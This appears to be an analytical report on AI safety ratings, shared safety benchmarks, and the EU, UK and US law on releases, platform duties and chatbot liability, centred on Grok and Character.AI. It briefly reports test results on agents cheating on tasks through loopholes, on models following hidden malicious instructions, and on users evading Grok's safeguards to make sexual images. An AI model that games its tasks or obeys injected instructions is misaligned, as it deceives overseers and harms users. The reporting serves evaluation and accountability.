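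Differences in who answered the survey weaken both of the comparisons that count most against the money explanation. Zhipu answered and Alibaba didn't, so Alibaba may have looked worse than it was. xAI failed to answer for the first time since the first edition, which could account for part of its fall. The institute had also added an indicator for major safety incidents, just after Grok produced a large number of sexualised images, and xAI got an F for current harms. That part of the fall reflects real harm, but it is weak evidence of how xAI tests its models.

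The bias also works against small developers. Writing system cards and answering a 35-question survey takes staff time, and a company with two safety specialists may reasonably prefer to have them test the model instead.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* adds that the grades are averaged expert opinions, not the results of an independent audit. A company can score well on disclosure and governance and still have a chatbot that behaves badly.

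Mistral, which ranked last, objected more specifically that the index doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*. Mistral publishes its weights, and some indicators do fit hosted models better. One, for example, covers whether a company stops users from removing safeguards through further training, which is much harder once the weights are public. But a company that publishes weights can still publish a safety framework and test a model before release. Zhipu also publishes weights, and it scored more than twice as high. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said it had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting an answer.

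### Copying other companies' commitments

A small developer can improve its safety framework more easily, because it can read what other companies have promised and adopt the best parts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much a company could improve this way. It scores the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a much smaller developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

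They then took the highest score any company had achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all the existing practices behind those scores would score 54%, three times the median.

The gap was widest in governance, meaning who makes safety decisions and who checks them. Combining the companies' best practices would score 75% there, while the median score was 20%. Many of these practices need very little computing power, such as naming an executive responsible for risk and saying who has the authority to stop a release. Only Anthropic described such an executive in detail. Microsoft, one of the world's largest companies, scored 25% on this criterion, the same as Cohere. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

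Copying other companies' practices helps less with measuring risk, where even the best practices combined would score only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" without providing a way to measure severity. A small developer therefore has no good example to follow, and it is unlikely to solve a problem that Google and OpenAI have not solved.

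The study counts companies' commitments but, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't measure how good they are or whether companies keep them. A company of ten people could put together a framework that scores 54% in an afternoon and never test its model. The commitments become useful when someone has time to carry them out, so a small company still has to pay for staff.

### Sharing the cost of tests

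Developers need fewer staff if they share tests. For example, Scale AI's *Fortress* describes a test of whether models refuse to help with weapons, terrorism and serious crime. The test has more than 1,010 harmful prompts written by experts, each paired with a harmless one on a similar subject. If an expert needed two hours for each pair and its grading instructions, writing the test would take about a year of full-time work. Running all the prompts once, at 2,000 tokens each, would cost about $24.

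With costs like these, it makes sense for one organisation to write a test and for everyone to use it. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index on this principle on 1 December 2026, as its *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains. The index combines five tests and applies them to 56 models, from small developers as well as OpenAI. The tests are versions of Fortress and three other public tests, plus a new one that checks whether models still refuse when users try common tricks.

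The index measures how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. Without the second measure, a model that refused everything would come first. Refusing harmful requests counts for more in the final score. If it counted for two thirds, a model that refused everything would score 67%, while one that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones would score 93%.

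Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models itself, without separate safety filters. This matches what people get when they download the weights. It may be unfair to developers that also host their models, such as Zhipu, because people who use GLM on Zhipu's servers get safety filters as well.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, a related set of tools, on the same day. It includes tests and further training to fix the weaknesses they find, and is available on the code-sharing site GitHub. A small team may benefit more from help fixing weaknesses than from another score. Nvidia and Microsoft also wrote the list of risks behind the Artificial Analysis index. Both companies make models, so they have an interest in which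 risks the list includes.

### How small and large developers compare on the same tests

The security company Gray Swan launched another public comparison that day, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It has 17 tests and reports on 78 models, and the company keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them.

One test measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, for example by exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's two newest models in 4.1%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Models from Zhipu and Moonshot were among the worst, but so were models from much richer companies. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger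 problems*, describes the argument that cheating on unimportant tasks is a warning about important ones.

A second test hides malicious instructions in material the model reads, the kind of attack that worked on Perplexity's Comet browser. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best: attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. They succeeded 64.7% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, and 94.3% against a model from Nvidia.

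Small developers did badly on both tests, but some companies with large budgets also had poor results. Google had the best model on one test and a very poor one on the other. Nvidia, which makes the processors most of its rivals depend on, had the worst result for hidden instructions. That result suggests that Gray Swan didn't favor Nvidia, which helped it develop 12 of the tests. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes.

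Part of the gap may come from publishing weights rather than from the developer's small size. Open-weight models generally did worse, and Nvidia's model also has open weights.

### What shared tests leave to the developer

The first version of the Artificial Analysis index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer often depends on judgement or context. It also leaves sexual images made without consent, flattery and the misuse of software tools for later versions. A developer could therefore get an excellent score and still repeat either Grok's image scandal or the GPT-4o update that flattered users.

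Testing can also miss conversations that go wrong slowly. MLCommons, an industry group, warns in its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* that its shared safety test uses single artificial prompts and doesn't cover long exchanges, which are central to companion apps. A good grade also means only that a model is about as safe as other current models or safer, within the risks tested.

Developers don't always use the tests that exist. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 3 Responsible AI* (2026) finds that almost all leading developers report how capable their models are, but that safety and fairness testing, though increasing, is not keeping up with advances in AI.

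Developers also can't use a shared test to monitor their own users. Each developer has to pay for its own monitoring, and the cost grows with the number of chats. Server costs also grow with the number of chats, and they are much higher. If a chat has ten exchanges, the 1,000 rented processors in the earlier example could host about 550,000 chats a day. If a filter flagged 0.1% of them, the developer would need six reviewers, who would cost about $1,200 a day, compared with $29,000 a day for the processors.

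If the filter flagged 1% of chats, as it might on an app where many users are lonely or distressed, the reviewers would cost about $11,000 a day, a serious expense for a small company. The company could still keep up by admitting new users only as fast as it hires reviewers. At a 1% flag rate, each reviewer on duty can handle the flags from 10,000 chats a day.

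## When legal duties begin and who answers for harm

Many safety duties begin at release, so it matters whether a chatbot counts as released when its developer admits the first users, even if the developer admits them only as fast as it can hire reviewers. Legislators define release in different ways, and neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 mentions betas in its definition.

### What counts as a release

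Under the AI Act, a model provider's main duties start when it places the model on the EU market. The Act defines this as "the first making available" of a model or system in the EU. Making available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free of charge".

The definition sets no minimum number of users and doesn't require a finished product. A company that gives away accounts now and plans to sell them later is probably already engaged in a commercial activity. The word "first" means a staged release has a single legal starting point, the day the first outside group in the EU gets access. If Zhipu had any coding subscribers in the EU on 23 November, it placed GLM-5.4 on the market that day, nine days before it opened the API. In that case, any test the law required before release was due before 23 November.

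The act exempts research, testing and development before that point, but not testing "in real world conditions." A developer can try some systems on the public without placing them on the market, but only under a special procedure for high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus extended the procedure to more high-risk products, but not to ordinary chatbots.

A developer could still argue that a small invited test isn't a release. The Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product law, says that a manufacturer doesn't place a product on the market by handing over pre-production units for testing. Giving an early version to twenty testers who work through set tasks fits that description fairly well, but giving it to ten thousand people from a waitlist who ask whatever they like does not.

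In California, a frontier developer must publish its launch report by the time it deploys a new model. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". It excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model", so whether a beta test counts as deployment depends largely on why the developer is running it.

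| Kind of test | EU AI Act: on the market? | SB 53: deployed? |
|---|---|---|
| Employees only | Probably not, if they only test it. Doubtful if they use it for real work, because the act also covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use | No, though staff of an affiliated company may be a third party |
| Invited beta, no fee | Probably, if testers use it freely. Doubtful if they follow a test plan on an early version | Doubtful. It depends on whether evaluation is the main purpose |
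| Subscriber-only access | Yes | Almost certainly, because a developer that charges will struggle to show that evaluation is its main purpose |
| Free public beta | Yes | Very probably, although the developer could argue that it mainly wants feedback |

It is unclear whether the private beta of Grok 4.5 counted as a deployment. SpaceX owned the developer, but Tesla is a separate company, so its engineers were arguably third parties. SpaceXAI could reply that they were evaluating the model. Musk's description fits both views, since engineers who find a model "genuinely useful" are both judging it and using it to do their jobs. If the beta was a deployment, the launch report was due by 28 June, ten days before the public launch.

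Some duties begin before any outsider has access. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a large enough training run. It must then report certain critical incidents, such as losing control of a model in a way that injures someone, even if it never releases the model. Other duties begin with the first user. California's companion chatbot law applies to anyone who makes such a chatbot available to a user in the state, with no exception for betas. China's rules for public generative AI services exempt companies that only develop or use the technology internally.

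### How X left Grok out of its risk reports

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) governs online platforms, and its strictest duties apply to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess a new feature before deploying it if it is likely to have a critical effect on their risks, even if they call it a beta. The duty falls on the platform rather than the feature's developer, so X had to assess Grok.

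Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports covered Grok. The third (X, 2025) covers the year to 30 June 2025, so it was too early to include the wave of sexualised images the following winter. But it could have covered Grok itself, which X had been offering to subscribers since late 2023.

Vergnolle examined the corporate and technical links between X and Grok, which comes in three variants, and concludes that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's own service or a related system. Vergnolle rejects the possible argument that the chatbot is a separate service from a separate company. The conclusion seems clearly right for the Grok account that replies to people on X, because its replies are posts on the platform. It is less obvious for Grok's own website, which people can use without visiting X.

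The Commission has already fined a platform's owners. It addressed its €120 million fine of December 2025 to four parties: X's Irish company; X Holdings, which owns that company; X.AI Holdings, which owns X Holdings; and Musk personally, as the majority shareholder. According to Fabbri, the Commission borrowed its reasoning from competition law. EU courts presume that a company that owns all of another decisively influences what the other does, unless the owner proves otherwise. The Commission therefore treated X and its owners as a "single economic unit" that together provided the service.

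The Commission fined X.AI Holdings because it owned X, not because its group had developed Grok, and none of the three violations was about the chatbot. A small developer that licenses its model to an unrelated social network would not have to share the network's fine on these grounds. But a group that owns both the developer and the platform can't protect the parent company by keeping the two in separate subsidiaries. SpaceX has owned xAI since February 2026, so the Commission could try to extend the same reasoning to SpaceX. That might also raise the maximum fine, which is 6% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover.

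### Where the EU and British investigations stand

The Commission opened its investigation into Grok on 26 January 2026 and had not reached a decision when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December. The investigation is partly about whether X carried out and submitted a risk assessment of Grok before deploying it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images*. The Commission can impose interim measures, accept commitments from X or find that X broke the law.

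Sigmalive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA* reports that the Commission had already asked X for information about Grok in September 2025, partly because of the chatbot's antisemitic posts that summer. Vergnolle argues that if the Commission can't enforce the DSA against sexual images of children, which are plainly illegal, it will have little hope of enforcing it against disinformation or addictive design.

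Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January but could not investigate the making of illegal images in the standalone Grok service, even though the same model could make the same images in both places. Ofcom (2026) explains that the Online Safety Act covers services where users encounter one another's content, search services and services that publish pornography. The act does not cover a chatbot that talks only to its user, doesn't search the web and can't produce pornography. A small developer could bring its product under the act by adding a feed where users share what they have made.

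Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), still listed the investigation as open in October. Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, setting aside the duties to protect children after X fixed a fault that had let some accounts see pornography without an age check. Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional notice of contravention, which must come before any final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

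Informal pressure produced some results sooner. In January, after contact with Ofcom, xAI restricted the standalone service from making or showing images of real people in revealing clothing, Ofcom reports. Reuters journalists were still getting sexualised pictures from Grok in late January, so this restriction evidently had gaps. SpaceXAI later stopped people in Britain from using the service to make or view pornographic images, and stopped companion characters such as "Ani" from having sexually explicit conversations with users there. Ofcom had limited powers over the standalone service, so these changes depended on the company's cooperation.

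Data protection law depends less on what kind of service a chatbot is, because it applies to companies that process information about people, including their photographs. Britain's privacy regulator announced that it was investigating both X and xAI (ICO, 2026). Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry into X the same month.

### What the EU ban on nudification tools covers

The AI Act's ban on systems that make sexual material involving children, or identifiable people who haven't consented, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026). The ban covers still images, video and audio.

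If a provider never intended its system to make such material, the ban applies only if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system's safeguards are inadequate. The safeguards have to match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. The provider also has to respond when people report misuse. The preamble's examples of safeguards include refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and ways to detect abuse, but it doesn't mention charging for access.

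A small developer therefore has to keep up with the best current methods, but only through measures that are reasonable for its system. The preamble also considers how a developer releases its system, including as open source. The ban doesn't apply if a user needs "significant technical modification" to get the material. A developer may have a defence if its downloadable model refuses until someone retrains it, but not if the model undresses people when simply asked.

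This ban would probably not have covered many of the pictures that Grok made in January. It excludes partly nude images that don't reveal intimate parts, such as an ordinary bikini picture, however humiliating. It also doesn't apply to people who use a chatbot privately, because the AI Act's rules for users cover only professional use, though national criminal law may still apply to them.

Enforcement against X could be awkward. When AI is built into a very large platform, the authorities are supposed to start with the platform's own risk assessment under the DSA, and X's assessment did not cover Grok. They can still investigate under the AI Act afterwards. Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed a new ban when it had not yet enforced its existing rules. One answer is that the DSA's duty to assess such risks applies only to the largest platforms, while the ban also applies to small developers,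 such as two people making a nudification app.

The ban could also have complicated safety testing, because a red team that gets a model to produce sexual images of children has produced illegal material. The preamble says the ban should not prevent legitimate testing for compliance where national law provides a defence, so a small developer should check that law before it starts testing.

### What a "beta" label can do

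Regulators can fine a company or order it to change its product, but injured people usually have to sue for compensation. A developer might hope that a beta label or a disclaimer in its terms will protect it from such claims.

A clear warning can help a developer defend against a claim that it hid a known fault, but the warning has to be specific, such as "This chatbot often gets drug doses wrong" rather than just "beta". A warning doesn't usually excuse a dangerous design that the developer could reasonably have made safer.

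State laws vary, but a disclaimer generally protects a seller better against claims for financial losses, particularly between businesses, than against claims for injuries to people. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, says that sellers of new products can't use disclaimers to defeat otherwise valid claims for injuries to people. A company whose website broke because of a beta coding tool may have accepted that risk in its contract. Someone harmed by another person's use of a chatbot, such as the woman in an altered photograph, may never have agreed to any terms.

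A court may find that even a user never agreed to a chatbot's terms. In August 2026 a California federal judge ruled that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. xAI therefore couldn't use a clause in those terms to move a user's privacy suit to Texas. A disclaimer in the same terms might well fail for the same reason.

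xAI has had more success against Ashley St. Clair, who sued in New York over sexualised images of her. In July a judge there refused to pause the transfer of her case to Texas, according to Mealey's' *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026). Clough (2026), in *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*, reports that in October a Texas judge also let xAI continue its own suit, which accuses her of breaking its terms by suing in New York. These rulings concern where and how the parties may sue. They don't decide whether xAI is responsible for the pictures.

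### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American ruling on a chatbot developer's liability involves Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters. Its developer, Character Technologies, opened it to the public as a beta in September 2022. Sewell Setzer began using it in April 2023, soon after he turned 14, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired the founders.

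On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in the Middle District of Florida, allowed most of the case to proceed. At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so Conway did not decide whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

The company had argued that its chatbot was software rather than a tangible good, so strict product liability did not apply, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Under strict liability, a plaintiff must show that a product was defective and caused harm, but not that the company was careless. Conway ruled that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from its design rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

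A missing age check falls on the design side of that line, while a character's opinion about death falls on the other. Many claims will be harder to classify, because a chatbot's training and instructions are part of its design and also shape what it tells people. For example, if a company instructs its chatbot to keep users talking as long as possible, that instruction will affect what the chatbot says.

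Conway also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. According to Futurism, she wrote that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She dismissed the claim that they had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, but let product liability claims continue against the company, its founders and Google. A larger partner may therefore have to defend itself in court over a small developer's chatbot.

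The law firm Winston & Strawn notes in *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* that the decision was one of the first of its kind. But Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, before a jury could decide whether the app was defective. Conway's ruling doesn't bind other courts, though lawyers can cite it. It still matters to small developers, because a company that loses a motion to dismiss may have to hand over internal documents and pay lawyers for years, even if it would eventually win.

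### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive settles that software, including AI systems, is a product. It covers software that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, whether people download it or use it on the company's servers. Member states must write the directive into national law by that date.

Someone who suffers harm has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court can consider how the company presented the product, so a beta label may have some influence. But according to the preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

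Several rules are especially important for chatbots:

- **Changes after launch.** A company that still controls its software can be liable for a defect that it introduces in an update, or for failing to supply a necessary safety update. A careless change to a hosted chatbot's instructions would be covered if it caused the right kind of harm.
- **Evidence.** A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. A developer that kept no record of its safety tests would be in a weak position.
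- **Unknown risks.** A company can generally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This depends on what was known in the field, so a small developer can't argue that it couldn't afford a well-known test.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. An invasion of privacy alone is not enough. If someone used a chatbot to alter a woman's photograph, she could claim under this law for a diagnosed anxiety disorder but not for humiliation alone.

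The allowance for small companies is very limited. If a company has to compensate someone because of a defective component in its product, it can normally try to recover the money from the component's maker. The two can agree in advance to waive that right if the component is software and its maker is a small enterprise, which means fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets. Chai has few enough employees to qualify, but its revenue is far too high. Even with a waiver, the injured person can still sue the small company directly.

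Non-commercial developers get a broader exemption, because the directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model's weights would probably qualify, but a company that does so to attract customers to its paid service probably would not.

Chatbots already on the market by 9 December stay under the 1985 rules, which don't mention software. But a substantial modification can bring an older product under the new law, so a company that replaces its chatbot's model every few months may not remain under the old rules for long.

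### The claims against xAI and its defence

The people suing xAI make broadly the same argument as Garcia did, that the company released a dangerous product without adequate safeguards. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a proposed class action from January. The lead plaintiff, a woman from South Carolina, says she posted a fully clothed picture of herself on X and found the next day that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a bikini. The complaint alleges that xAI knew the danger to women and girls and chose to profit from demand for such images, according to *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

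Four people were suing xAI by the time it asked the court in San José to halt the case while it sought a transfer to Texas, KQED reported in *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. The judge refused both requests on 28 September (Konnath, 2026, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). The court has not decided whether the allegations are true.

Three teenagers from Tennessee have also sued, alleging that Grok turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, expects the case to test Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for content that others provide. xAI could point out that users supply the photograph and the request. The teenagers have a strong reply, because the law doesn't cover content that a company helped create, and Grok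 made the altered picture.

xAI has raised a free speech defence in another case. Minnesota passed a law against AI nudification, with civil penalties of up to $500,000, and xAI sued three days before it was due to take effect on 1 August. It argued that the law was an overbroad ban on speech and on "the tools of visual expression". A federal judge refused in September to suspend the law during the case, as CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit* reports. The judge found that xAI had waited too long and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The case itself continues.

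The company has also sued a user, accusing him of breaking its terms by generating child sexual abuse material with prompts he designed to defeat Grok's safeguards, according to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. The article describes this as apparently the first time an AI company has sued a user over what its own system produced.

### The user who asks and the developer who answers

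xAI's suit rests on a reasonable principle. Someone who asks for a fake nude of a colleague has chosen the victim and usually knows that it is wrong. Courts don't normally hold the maker of photo-editing software responsible for a forged picture. If developers had to pay for everything their users did, a small company might make its chatbot refuse many harmless requests, or shut it down.

Grok makes the picture itself and can refuse to, so the comparison with photo-editing software fails. Its developer also decides who gets access, which safeguards apply to them and whether the result appears in public.

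Blame depends largely on how hard the user had to work to get the harmful output. Someone who spends days getting around good safeguards bears most of it. But the Reuters journalists usually got sexualised pictures from Grok just by asking. xAI may be right that one defendant designed his prompts to defeat its safeguards, but that doesn't explain why the journalists' simple requests worked.

A court can hold both the company and the user responsible. Under the EU's new directive, a company with a defective product owes an injured person the same amount even if someone else also contributed to the harm. The company may be able to recover some of the money from the user afterwards, if the user can be found and is able to pay.

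Small developers may be unable to pay for the harm their chatbots cause, which gives them less reason to prevent it. Suppose a chatbot has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion in harm, and a safeguard costing $200,000 a year would remove the risk. The expected harm is $1 million a year, so the safeguard is worth buying. But a company worth $50 million can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $50,000 a year. It would save money by going without the safeguard, while a company worth several billion dollars would buy it.

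Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it weakens the case for relying on lawsuits instead of safety rules for small companies. Lawmakers could require the safeguard before release, or require developers to carry insurance with premiums that reflect the risk. Insurance would work better for common harms than for catastrophes, because insurers have very little data to price events that have never happened.
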